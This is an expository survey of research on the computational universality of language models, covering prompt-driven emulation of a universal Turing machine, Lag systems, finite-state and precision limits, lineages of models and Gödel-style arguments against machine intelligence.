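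Their examples have the same problem. One is listing every string of k tokens over a given vocabulary, which takes exponential time. But a model that lists them writes at least one token for each string, so its total work grows with the list. They claim that counting the strings is equally hard, although the answer is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power k. Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the school method. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, and the square of that number is more than n³ for any n.

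They also overestimate how hard it is to check an answer. To verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they count about 10¹⁷ possible routes but rule out shortcuts. A standard method that stores the best route through each subset of cities needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or roughly 400 million for 20. For other problems, such as Sudoku, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Even when a calculation is too long, the theorem does not force a model to give a false answer, since the model could output a statement that it was unable to finish.

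Sikka and Sikka's argument about the number of steps, that the token budget for reasoning is far smaller than many complex tasks require, holds up better. Le and colleagues' theorem supports the general point, because any fixed polynomial allowance of tokens excludes some solvable problems. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that Sikka and Sikka mention, shows how quickly a real budget can run out. Moving n discs from one peg to another takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, which would overfill a window of a million tokens even at one token per move. Summarizing earlier moves would keep the text within the window, but the model would still have to write out every move. At the same one token per move and 100 tokens per second, 30 discs would take about four months.

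This limit is practical and depends on price, speed and the size of the context window. It affects language models much more than ordinary software, because a model uses billions of operations on a step that a processor could do in a handful. This gives developers a good reason to let a model write a short program and run it elsewhere, and Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can do more than a single model. People face a practical limit too, since someone who moved one disc per second would need 12 days for 20 discs and 34 years for 30.

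## Existing models made to run a universal machine

The universality proofs described so far use transformer weights chosen for the proof, so they do not apply to any model a company has trained. Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, instead looked for prompts that would make trained models carry out the steps of a known universal machine, without changing their weights.

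The machine is U15,2, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states and two tape symbols, 0 and 1, and no known universal machine with two symbols has fewer states. Its rule table has 30 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. For example, if the machine reads a 0 in state A, it leaves the 0 in place, moves right and switches to state B. If it reads a 1, it leaves it in place, moves right and stays in A. One of the 30 entries makes it halt. A model that applies these entries without error can therefore run any program if it is connected to a memory that can grow.

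### A language model as the processor

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters. Like any model with a fixed context window, it is a finite-state machine by itself, so Schuurmans connected it to an external memory that stores values under names. Each square of the tape has a number as its name, "i" holds the position of the machine's head, and "op" holds the next prompt. The system repeats this cycle:

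1. The software fetches the prompt stored under "op" and inserts the symbol at the head's position.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a short reply.
3. The software searches the reply for fixed patterns. It then writes the new symbol on the tape, adds 1 to the head's position or subtracts 1 from it, and stores the next state's prompt under "op".
4. If "op" now contains the word "halt", the system stops.

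Each state has its own prompt. The prompt for state A is written in terse code, which in English would read roughly: "The result is: write 0, move right, go to B. If 0 = 1, the result is instead: write 1, move right, go to A. What is the result?" The first number after "if" is the tape symbol, which the software inserted. Here the condition is false, so the correct reply is "write 0, move right, go to B." Before each question come worked examples of the same form, including 13 of the machine's own cases with the correct answers.

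The prompts contain neither the head's position nor any other part of the tape, so the model receives only 29 different prompts, however long the computation runs. (There are 29 rather than 30 because state F does the same thing on either symbol.) Schuurmans sent all 29 to the model and confirmed that every reply was correct. He used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply.

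This finite check is enough for a proof by induction. If the stored tape, position and state match those of U15,2 before a cycle, a correct reply ensures that they match after it. They therefore match after any number of cycles, for any program on the tape. Running a few sample programs to the end could not have proved this.

The model does little of the computing in this system. The prompts contain the rule table, the software handles the memory and arithmetic, and the model chooses between two replies given in the prompt. Schuurmans restricted the software to operations a finite-state machine can perform, so that the software alone would not make the system universal. But a finite-state machine could also choose between two replies. In a later paper, he and two co-authors accept that the external parsing weakens the result, because the parsing does some of the computing.

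Schuurmans reports that the model's behaviour was brittle even on this small task, and that some other models of the time failed at it. He could not get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if, then, else", so he used only "if, then". A smaller universal machine, with six states and four symbols, would have needed three conditions per state, and he could make that work only with a much clumsier construction.

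### Lag systems

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory and most of the parsing. They used the Lag system, a model of computation that Wang introduced in 1963 and that resembles text generation. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, appends that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. It stops when no rule matches or when it writes a halt symbol.

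A toy example shows how such a system can move a Turing machine's head. The letters stand for the squares of a tape, and a capital letter marks the head's position. The rules look at two letters at a time:

- If both are lower case, append the first one unchanged.
- If only the second is a capital, append the first one as a capital.
- If only the first is a capital, append it in lower case.

| Step | String | First two letters | Letter appended |
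|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b C d | a b | a |
| 2 | b C d a | b C | B |
| 3 | C d a B | C d | c |
| 4 | d a B c | d a | d |
| Result | a B c d | | |

After four steps, the letters are back in their original order and the head has moved one square to the left, from c to b. The string works as a queue, like the context window in Li and Wang's proof.

Moving the head to the right is much harder, because each rule depends on only two neighbouring symbols and the queue turns in one direction. The marker could reach the square on its right by going left all the way round, but the string would then have no record of where it started. Schuurmans and his co-authors solve this by leaving a second marker at the starting square and sending two more around the string, one fast and one slow, which they compare to the second and minute hands of a clock. When the slow marker arrives just to the right of the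 starting square, it marks where the head should go.

For a string of n symbols, one step of the Turing machine takes 2n steps of the Lag system if the head moves left, and about n³ if it moves right. With 1,000 symbols, a move left takes 2,000 steps and a move right takes about a billion.

In the toy system, each step deletes one symbol and appends one, so the string never changes length. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that no such system is universal, because its memory cannot grow beyond the initial string. They therefore add a few rules that append two symbols. The system applies these rules when the head runs off the end of the used tape and needs another blank square.

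### Gemini and Llama as Lag systems

Translating U15,2 into a Lag system produced 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each symbol combines a square's content with a machine state and a marker, either of which may be blank. Sixteen of the rules append two symbols. Schuurmans and his co-authors tested the rules on Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, again with greedy decoding.

The system prompt, a fixed text that comes before every input, contained the whole list of rules. The software added the next two symbols of the string after this prompt, and the model replied with one or two symbols. The software then appended the reply to the end of the string and moved its two-symbol window forward by one symbol. The model's output therefore went to the end of a string that could be far longer than the context window, instead of directly following the text the model had just read, as it would in a chatbot.

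The proof again consists of checking every case. The symbols can form 68,644 pairs, but only the pairs covered by the 2,027 rules can come up before the machine halts. After some experimentation, the researchers found a system prompt that led the model to answer all 2,027 correctly. Every step of any simulation is one of these cases, so the model reproduces U15,2 exactly on any input.

The paper describes the model as "unaided", which is true only in a limited sense. The software no longer handles variables or addresses, but it still stores the string, picks out the next two symbols and calls the model again. Cui, Wei and He would count this as context management. The method is also too slow to be practical. At ten calls per second, moving the head one square right in a string of 1,000 symbols would take about three years, whereas the 2023 system needed one call.

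Google has since deprecated Gemini 1.5 Pro, so outsiders can no longer check the result. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. Its version of the Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search tried different system prompts, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until the model applied every rule correctly.

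They then tried small, untrained networks with random weights. Such a network cannot follow written instructions, so the researchers trained a codebook that assigns a vector to each symbol. The network takes the vectors for two symbols as input, and its output counts as the symbol with the nearest vector. The researchers tested three architectures, including an attention network and a recurrent network, with 30 random initialisations. Once the vectors had 64 entries, every run found a codebook that made the network apply all 1,857 rules correctly.

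Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training does not give a language model its computational power. In their view, training makes the model more programmable, meaning people can get it to perform a computation by describing that computation in ordinary language.

The experiment with random networks is weaker support for this than it first appears, because the codebook was trained on the rules themselves. With 249 symbols and 64 entries for each, the codebook has about 16,000 adjustable numbers, while the outputs of all 1,857 rules would fit into about 15,000 bits. The codebook could therefore hold the whole rule table, and the random network may do little more than mix two vectors. The result shows that a random network can be part of a universal machine, but not that it contains useful algorithms that the right prompt could activate.

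Lewandowski and his co-authors also argue that when language models fail tests of planning or reasoning, the cause cannot be an inherent computational limit. Some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, so they say such failures can in principle be attributed to the prompt. This is correct for their decoding method. But for a hard planning problem, somebody might have to write a complete planning program, encoded for U15,2, into the prompt, and the model would then only look up rules. The published failures instead concern whether a model can find a plan when a user describes the problem in English.

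### One transformer for every program

*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one fixed transformer can run any program in its prompt. The transformer generates text in the usual way, adding each token directly after the last, with no special decoding loop, but its weights were constructed mathematically rather than trained.

The prompt is a list of simple instructions for a machine with two tapes. An instruction can move a head, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another line depending on the current symbol. A program that adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s needs five lines:

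1. If the square contains 0, jump to line 4.
2. Move right.
3. If the square contains 1, jump to line 2.
4. Write 1.
5. Halt.

The transformer runs the program by logging each step, as in the Turing machine simulation in the previous section. If the tape contains two 1s, the log reads: no jump, move right, jump back one line, move right, no jump, write 1, halt. The input also consists of log entries, as if the machine had just written it on the tape. The number of plus or minus signs gives a jump's distance, so 23 different tokens are enough for programs of any length.

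Storage alone cannot explain this result, because a finite set of weights cannot memorise infinitely many functions and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs. The method is also fairly efficient, needing at most on the order of t log t tokens for a computation that takes an ordinary Turing machine t steps. Like Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, this one assumes hard attention and slowly growing precision.

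| Result | Weights | Where the tape is stored | How correctness was established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans | Trained (Flan-U-PaLM 540B) | External memory with named entries | Check of 29 prompts |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Trained (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | String that software feeds in two symbols at a time | Check of 2,027 rules |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Trained (Llama 4) | The same | Check of 1,857 rules |
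| *Ask, and it shall be given* | Built by hand | The model's own text | Mathematical proof |

None of these results combines trained weights with ordinary text generation, so they leave open whether a chatbot, used in the normal way, could execute an arbitrary long program from its prompt. That would also depend on how often the chatbot makes mistakes over many steps.

### Does universality refute the "stochastic parrot" charge?

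Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, argue that a transformer is a programmable computer. They are answering critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models stitch together likely sequences of words without reasoning. They describe an "Associative Turing Machine", which replaces the tape with a memory searched by content. In each cycle, the machine forms a query from its current state, retrieves a weighted mixture of the most similar entries, and computes a new state from the result.

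Poggio and Buchet match this cycle to the parts of a transformer block, where attention reads and the feed-forward network updates. The keys and values serve as the stored program, with each key as a condition and each value as its consequence. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, takes the place of the human programmer. They conclude from their equivalence theorem that attention-based architectures can solve any problem a standard computer can, given enough time and memory.

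The comparison helps show how attention can support computation, but a transformer's keys and values depend on the text as well as on the weights, so the "program" is partly in the prompt. More importantly, the theorem concerns only expressive power, so the claim that training compiles an algorithm into the weights needs separate evidence.

Universality also cannot refute the charge that language models are stochastic parrots, because even the simplest statistical language models can be universal. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol by looking up the previous n − 1 symbols in a table, which makes it close to a literal stochastic parrot. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under the same decoding method they used for Gemini. A language model may well do more than repeat likely word sequences, but showing this requires evidence other than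 universality.

### A lookup table in place of the model

The same problem arises in the first demonstration. A lookup table of at most 30 entries, giving the correct reply for each state and symbol, could replace Flan-U-PaLM and its 540 billion parameters. The system would otherwise be unchanged and would still be universal. For Gemini, the table would need 2,027 entries. Universality therefore does not distinguish a language model from very simple devices, and it is not evidence of general intelligence.

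This objection does not show that a language model is only a lookup table. A processor's control unit also follows a finite set of rules, and the computer is universal because the processor works with a large memory and runs in a loop. A person who followed the table for U15,2 with pencil and paper would also form a universal system, but nobody would take this as a measure of their intelligence. The demonstrations use only a tiny part of what the model can do, so they give little information about the rest.

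A system is either universal or not, so Flan-U-PaLM with a memory can compute everything that a much newer model with a memory can. The newer model might only need less careful prompting, as Schuurmans expected. The rise in test scores since 2022 must therefore have causes other than a gain in universality.

Schuurmans and his co-authors say that a language model adds a "far superior interface" for people to express what they want computed, and gives up none of a conventional computer's ultimate power. A user can hope for useful results without formalising the problem or writing an algorithm.

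Everyday use of chatbots supports the claim about the interface, but these experiments do not test it. The 2023 prompts are terse code that took considerable effort to get right, and the Gemini prompt is a list of 2,027 formal rules. In both cases, the model acts as a processor, a job an ordinary chip does far faster and more cheaply. The claim about "ultimate power" also does not account for running time.

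The reply does point to an ability that matters more for AGI, that of turning an informal request into a suitable computation. A 30-entry table cannot do this, and language models differ widely in how well they do it. A system that did it reliably for most cognitive tasks would meet several definitions of AGI, but its universality would not explain how it acquired the ability.

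## Fixed models, agents and successions of models

Schuurmans and his co-authors call language models computationally universal, while Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, conclude that "No LLM is Turing complete". The two claims are compatible because Schuurmans's software kept a string that could grow without limit, whereas Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a model of fixed size with no outside storage.

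### The model and its context manager

Cui and colleagues divide a working language model into three fixed parts: the transformer, the decoding rule that turns its probabilities into a token, and the context manager, which is software that chooses which tokens enter the window at each step. The transformer's window and precision never change, so only the text the context manager stores can grow. Such systems are Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, a single combination of the three parts simulates it on inputs of every length.

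Cui and colleagues accept proofs about families of growing models as statements about the resources a computation needs, but not as proofs of Turing completeness. Their criticism applies more to Li and colleagues' construction, in which the model itself has to grow, than to Merrill and Sabharwal's, in which the weights stay the same and only the window and precision grow. Similarly, a sorting program needs more memory for a longer list but remains the same program. However, nobody can increase a deployed model's precision during a conversation.

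A fixed system's computational power depends heavily on its context manager. Many coding assistants summarise the conversation when the window fills up, so everything the model retains about the earlier text must fit in a summary of limited length. There are only finitely many such summaries, so the system is a finite-state machine and cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries allow much more computation because the context window grows with the memory of the machine being simulated.

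A context manager can also slide the window along a stored string, deleting one token at the front and appending the model's output at the end. A prompt of n tokens then provides about n tokens of working memory, which is enough to match brackets to any depth. Like the Lag system that Schuurmans et al. used, this setup is universal only if it can sometimes append more tokens than it deletes.

Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is universal regardless of what the model computes. The same is true of any chatbot with a code tool and enough storage, but the universality then comes from Python.

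### How large a finite machine can be

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen compare a fixed model with a finite-state transducer, a finite-state machine that writes output as it reads. Their transducer can move back and forth over its input but cannot write on it. They first prove that for any given model, there is a transducer that imitates it. A trained model has a limited number of bits, so it has only finitely many states, and with a deterministic decoding rule it always does the same thing in the same situation.

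Conversely, they show that for any transducer and any length n, some fixed model imitates the transducer on inputs of up to n symbols. The model treats the transducer's rules as words and predicts which rule comes next. They conclude that fixed models and transducers have equal power, within the limits of the model's window. The proof of the converse needs a family of models, however, because a single transducer handles inputs of every length and each model imitates it only up to a fixed length.

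The number of different contexts a model can face is finite but very large. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million, it is 10 to the power 5,000,000, far too many for anyone to write out the transducer's table. But each token takes only about 17 bits to store, so a full window holds about two megabytes, and any device with two megabytes of memory has about as many states. Finiteness alone therefore excludes only tasks that need more than about two megabytes of working memory.

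Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also prove that a large enough model can imitate any Turing machine whose memory stays within a fixed limit. They treat each complete situation of the machine (the contents of its tapes, the positions of its heads and its state) as one word of an artificial language. Each word has exactly one correct successor, so predicting the next word carries out the machine's next step. This is extremely wasteful because the vocabulary must include every possible tape content, and a binary tape of 1,000 squares has about 10³⁰¹ of them. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen leave open whether a smaller vocabulary would be enough. Li and Wang's later proof shows that it is, because it uses one token for each square instead of one for the whole tape.

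Human language is generally more complex than anything a finite-state machine can recognise at every length, so the finite-state result raises the question of how models can handle it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen answer that such a machine can recognise any finite portion of a language. They also use the result to explain why models have trouble with simple arithmetic and planning, but it cannot explain these failures. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes at most a few hundred bits of memory, so a model that gets the sum wrong does not fail for lack of states.

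### Advice and lineages

A single model cannot exceed its memory limit, but developers keep replacing models with larger ones. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen represent this as a lineage, a sequence of fixed models in which each takes over from the one before. The switch happens when, for example, the current model reaches its memory limit or a technical upgrade arrives. The new model keeps the knowledge its predecessor built up and continues with the same stream of inputs. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen had already studied lineages of simpler machines with Peter Verbaan in *Lineages of Automata* (2004).

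They compare lineages to interactive Turing machines with advice. An interactive Turing machine receives its input as a stream, so later inputs can respond to earlier outputs, as in a conversation with a chatbot. Advice is an extra string that the machine receives without computing it. The advice depends only on the length of the input so far, and it need not be something an algorithm could produce.

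This freedom can add a great deal of power, as *Beyond the Turing Limit* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2001) had shown with the halting problem. Some Turing machines eventually stop when given their own descriptions. Among those with descriptions n symbols long, one runs longest, and its description is the advice for length n. To find out whether another machine of that length stops on its own description, one runs the two machines in alternation, a step at a time. If the longest-running machine stops first, the other will never stop. The method is simple given the advice, but no algorithm can find the longest-running machine for every n.

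The 2024 paper outlines proofs that lineages and interactive Turing machines with advice are equally powerful. A lineage can imitate a machine with advice by having each model simulate it until the tape gets too long or new advice arrives. A larger model with the new advice built in then takes over. Conversely, a Turing machine with advice can imitate any lineage, because its advice can be a complete description of each new model.

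Wiedermann and van Leeuwen see this as confirmation of their Extended Church–Turing Thesis, which holds that interactive Turing machines with advice can model all effective information processing, including systems that interact with their surroundings and change over time. But this is a weak test of the thesis, because it is hard to imagine a digital system that would refute it if advice may contain a full description of whatever comes next.

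### Are lineages more powerful than Turing machines?

Because advice can make Turing machines more powerful, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that lineages of language models have "super-Turing" power. They also infer that generating knowledge is not, in general, algorithmic.

All of this extra power comes from the choice of models. If a computable procedure builds each successor, for instance by running a fixed training program on fixed data, an ordinary Turing machine could run the same procedure and simulate the resulting model without advice. If developers also use new data or make new design decisions, an ordinary interactive machine that received the same information as input could still compute the next model. A lineage goes beyond Turing machines only if something outside it supplies information that no algorithm could produce.

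Random numbers in training make little difference to computational power. An endless series of coin flips is almost certainly uncomputable, because there are far more such series than programs, but producing one does not make a coin a super-Turing computer.

Real lineages are also finite. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen observed in a 2001 report that only a finite part of a sequence of automata can become active in finite time. A single Turing machine could store descriptions of all the models in a finite lineage, so only an endless lineage could have super-Turing power. The conclusion does not depend on anything special about language models. The 2001 report used sequences of finite automata, and *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Interactive Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) proves the same equivalence for a different kind of network.

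Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that they mean only that ordinary interactive Turing machines cannot simulate lineages, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems. This denial is hard to reconcile with their theorems. The equivalence covers every machine with advice, including the one that answers halting questions, so some lineage must answer them too. More generally, if no Turing machine can reproduce a system's outputs, predicting those outputs is an undecidable problem, and the system solves it by producing them. The denial is reasonable for lineages that someone could build by a computable procedure, but such lineages have no super-Turing power.

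If a computable procedure builds ever larger models, the succession can have the full power of an ordinary interactive Turing machine, even though each model is finite. One model's memory limit therefore does not limit the whole succession. However, the proof uses successors designed for this purpose and does not show that commercial upgrades would have the same effect.

### Fixed weights and ever longer inputs

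Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, consider a single transformer with fixed weights whose attention covers its whole input and chain of thought, however long they get. They prove that with fixed precision, such a transformer cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but beyond some length the model can no longer give a different answer for each sum. This is because it marks positions by rotating vectors, and with rounded numbers these rotations eventually repeat. Rounding also turns very small attention weights into zero. The same proof covers any task in which repeating part of the input a different number of times always gives a different answer.

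Qiao and colleagues then allow exact numbers. Suppose two prompts of n tokens differ in a single token other than the last. In a transformer with L layers, the final outputs for the two prompts differ by at most

C × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n,

where C depends on the transformer but not on the prompt. The bound follows from the way attention spreads out. A fixed model's attention scores have a maximum and a minimum, so at position j, no earlier token can receive more than a fixed multiple of 1/j of the attention. After one layer, the changed token therefore shifts the vector at position j by at most about 1/j. The next layer can average these shifts over all positions up to n, and since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is roughly ln n, the result is about (ln n)/n. Each further layer can add another factor of ln n. For every depth, Qiao and colleagues also construct a transformer that reaches this bound up to a constant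 factor.

Changing one digit in a calculation can change the answer, but on long enough inputs it leaves the model's scores for the next token almost the same. If the two calculations need different next tokens, the model cannot choose correctly in both while keeping a fixed margin over the alternatives. Chain of thought does not remove this difficulty, because the texts generated for the two calculations must differ at some point, and until then the changed digit is the only difference in the model's input. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation avoids the problem because hard attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, however small its lead.

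The bound is of very little use at lengths that occur in practice. For 32 layers, (ln n)³¹/n increases until n reaches about 3 × 10¹³ tokens, and falls below 1 only at about 10⁶⁸ tokens. The constant C can also be large. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, a single position in a window of a million tokens can receive 99.8% of the attention, so a model can in principle pick out one digit from that window.

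Qiao and colleagues also study exact transformers that always choose the highest-scoring token, without a required margin. They prove that if only a small number of chains of thought count as acceptable, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that imitates certain Turing machines, including one for arithmetic. The result for arithmetic requires that number to grow more slowly than about the square root of the input length. This is a strong restriction, since the number of ways to word a calculation normally grows exponentially with the length of the text. They acknowledge that their results for exact numbers do not carry over to the finite precision that deployed models use.

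They regard it as an open question whether an exact transformer could be Turing complete without such conditions. They count Jiang and colleagues' proof for softmax transformers among the proofs that apply only up to a given length.

### An agent with memory

For every Turing machine, however, Qiao and colleagues construct a transformer-based agent that imitates it on inputs of every length, with fixed precision throughout. The agent has a memory that can grow, one transformer that makes decisions and another that carries them out. Simple tools find a passage in the memory, replace it, check whether to stop and extract the final answer.

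The bracket-matching machine from the first section shows how the agent works. Suppose the tape contains (()), the head is on the third square and the state is "Find a closer", or C for short. The memory stores this as ( ( C ) ), with the state just before the symbol under the head. The search tool sends the passage ( C ) to the transformer, which outputs O ( X, where O stands for "Find its opener". The replacement tool replaces the passage with this output, and the memory now contains ( O ( X ). The machine has crossed out the closing bracket and moved one square to the left.

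Each call to the transformer involves only a short passage, however long the tape is, which avoids the problems with long inputs. The tools are the same for every Turing machine and take time proportional to the length of the text. The agent needs at most one more cycle than the number of steps the machine takes, so it is far more efficient than a Lag system. As in Schuurmans's work, however, a finite table of rules could replace the transformers, and the weights in the proof are constructed by hand.

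Qiao and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. They used Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air in two ways:

- As a single model, each received the whole expression and could write up to 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning.
- As an agent, the model chose the next operation in one call and calculated its result in another. Tools fetched the numbers and wrote the result back into the expression, but did no arithmetic and corrected no mistakes.

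At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was 23 percentage points higher than the single model's for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better, or even worse, because every additional call is another opportunity for error. The overall results for GLM were:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
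| Replies cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operation and 66 from miscalculating. If an agent needs 60 calls to evaluate an expression with 30 operators, and errors are independent, each call must be right about 98.9% of the time for the agent to solve half of such expressions.

The experiment is good evidence that splitting up a long calculation helps, but it hardly tests the theorems. Expressions with 30 operators are far too short for rounded position codes or thinly spread attention to be a likely cause of failure. The agent could also write about 30,000 tokens, in 60 calls of up to 512 tokens each, while the single model was limited to 1,024. That limit was probably not the main problem for GLM, because only 11 of its 352 errors were cut-off or malformed replies. Even so, the comparison does not separate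 the benefit of external memory from that of additional computation.

### Does a language model always have to stop?

Another argument against Turing completeness comes from the definition of a language model. Logrus Global's *Why no AGI can be built with language models* presents it in notes on a May 2024 talk by the computer scientist Ryan Cotterell. A language model assigns probabilities to finite texts, and these probabilities add up to one, so a text sampled from the model is finite with probability one. But a Turing machine must be able to run forever. The notes conclude that no language model is Turing complete or can be a general-purpose reasoner, and that none can therefore lead to AGI.

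Software that generates one token after another might never produce the end symbol, so the definition alone does not settle whether a transformer stops. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers stop with probability one, a property it calls tightness. Whether a model is tight depends on how fast the probability of the end symbol falls as the text gets longer. In one small recurrent network, this probability is 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t, which falls so fast that the network has about a 30% chance of running for ever. In another, it is 1/(t + 1), which falls slowly enough for the network to stop with probability one.

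All transformers with a fixed number of layers are tight, meaning that they eventually stop writing with probability 1. Their token vectors come from a finite list, and the layers keep the results within fixed bounds however long the text is. The probability of the end symbol therefore never falls below some ε > 0, so the chance that the model is still writing after t steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows.

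This theorem applies when the model samples from its full probability distribution. With greedy decoding, which Schuurmans and his co-authors used, the model stops only if the end symbol is the most probable token, so it can run forever. Some sampling methods exclude improbable tokens, which may include the end symbol. Even under full sampling, ε may be extremely small. If the end symbol had a probability of 10⁻¹² at each step, the model would write a trillion tokens on average, which would take more than 300 years at 100 tokens per second. An agent's software can also call the model again whenever it stops.

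The proof's lower limit on probability applies to every token in the vocabulary, so a model that samples from all of them always has some chance of writing a wrong one. In a long enough computation, it will almost certainly make a mistake, which will remain unless something corrects it.

The argument's last step, from Turing completeness to general reasoning, depends on how "general-purpose reasoner" is defined. *Computational Expressivity of Neural Language Models* (Butoi, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial Cotterell co-wrote, calls "Turing complete" a fair rephrasing of the term. This standard counts Watanabe's six-state universal machine as a general-purpose reasoner but excludes a person who is certain to stop thinking one day. The tutorial does not treat the halting argument as settling the question, since it also covers a construction in which transformers simulate Turing machines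 by storing information in the text they generate.

*Two views of a language model* (Cotterell, 2026) distinguishes the model as a probability distribution from the model as a device that carries out algorithms. The halting argument is sound for the probability distribution, but it does not show which algorithms the same weights can carry out under a different decoding rule.

### The results side by side

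The main theorems agree once the system, its memory and its precision are specified:

| System | Memory | Precision | Conclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, fixed number of layers | The input only | Bits grow with log n | Only problems in TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Fixed model and window | Fixed | Fixed | Finite-state transducer | Wiedermann and van Leeuwen |
| Fixed model that summarises a full window | Fixed | Fixed | Finite-state machine | Cui and colleagues |
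| Fixed model that appends one token for each one deleted | Proportional to the input | Fixed | More than a finite-state machine, but not universal | Cui and colleagues |
| Fixed model as a Lag system | Stored string that can grow | Fixed | Turing complete | Schuurmans and colleagues |
| Fixed softmax model that sees all its text | Grows with the text | Fixed | Cannot do arithmetic at every length | Qiao and colleagues |
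| The same, with a fixed margin between tokens | Grows with the text | Exact | Cannot do arithmetic at every length | Qiao and colleagues |
| Hard-attention model that sees all its text | Grows with the text | Bits grow with log t | Turing complete | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Agent with simple tools | External, can grow | Fixed | Turing complete | Qiao and colleagues |
| Lineage of models | Grows from model to model | Fixed for each model | Interactive Turing machine with advice, or without it if a computable procedure builds the models | Wiedermann and van Leeuwen for the version with advice |

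Every Turing-complete system in the table has a memory that can grow without limit, which no physical device has. People still call laptops universal because the same processor could continue a computation if somebody kept adding storage. A language model with external storage can be universal in the same sense.

Brains are finite too, since they have a limited number of neurons and physics appears to limit how much information any region of finite size and energy can hold. Without paper, few people could keep even a hundred arbitrary symbols of a tape in mind. If finite memory ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence as well, unless human thought involves something other than computation.

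## Arguments that intelligence lies beyond any program

Universality supports the case for AGI only if some program can match human intelligence. If human thought depends on something no program can reproduce, a machine that can run every program will still fall short of it. The best argument that some program can match human intelligence comes from physics.

### Simulating a brain

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This idea, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, goes further than the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only calculation by explicit rules. Landgrebe and Smith, who reject the argument that others build on it, set that argument out in three steps:

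1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how its state changes over time.
3. By the principle, a universal computer can simulate these changes to any desired accuracy.

If so, a suitable program could in principle do whatever a brain does. Deutsch's universal computer is a quantum computer, because he showed that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. However, an ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities of a quantum computer's results to any desired accuracy, so quantum effects do not make the brain uncomputable, though they may make it very slow to simulate. The most direct method stores 2ⁿ numbers for n two-state particles, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

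The principle is a conjecture, as Landgrebe and Smith point out. Its main support is that nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine cannot. Even if it is true, it implies only that a program equivalent to a brain exists, not that training would find it.

### From the halting problem to Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that intelligence lies beyond any program starts from the halting problem. No program can always tell whether another program will stop. This limits what mathematicians can prove within a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof.

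Suppose a formal system proves only true statements, and proves every true statement of the form "program P never stops". We could then find out whether any program P stops by running it while searching through all possible proofs for one that P never stops. Eventually, either P would stop or the search would find the proof. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for every formal system that proves only true statements, there is some program that never stops, but the system cannot prove that it never stops.

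Kurt Gödel had reached a closely related result in 1931. For a formal system S that includes simple arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in S". If S proved G, it could also check that proof and thereby prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

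### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) used this theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind:

1. A machine has only a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions.
2. One can write these down as rules of inference and axioms. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system S.
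3. If S is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce S's Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot.

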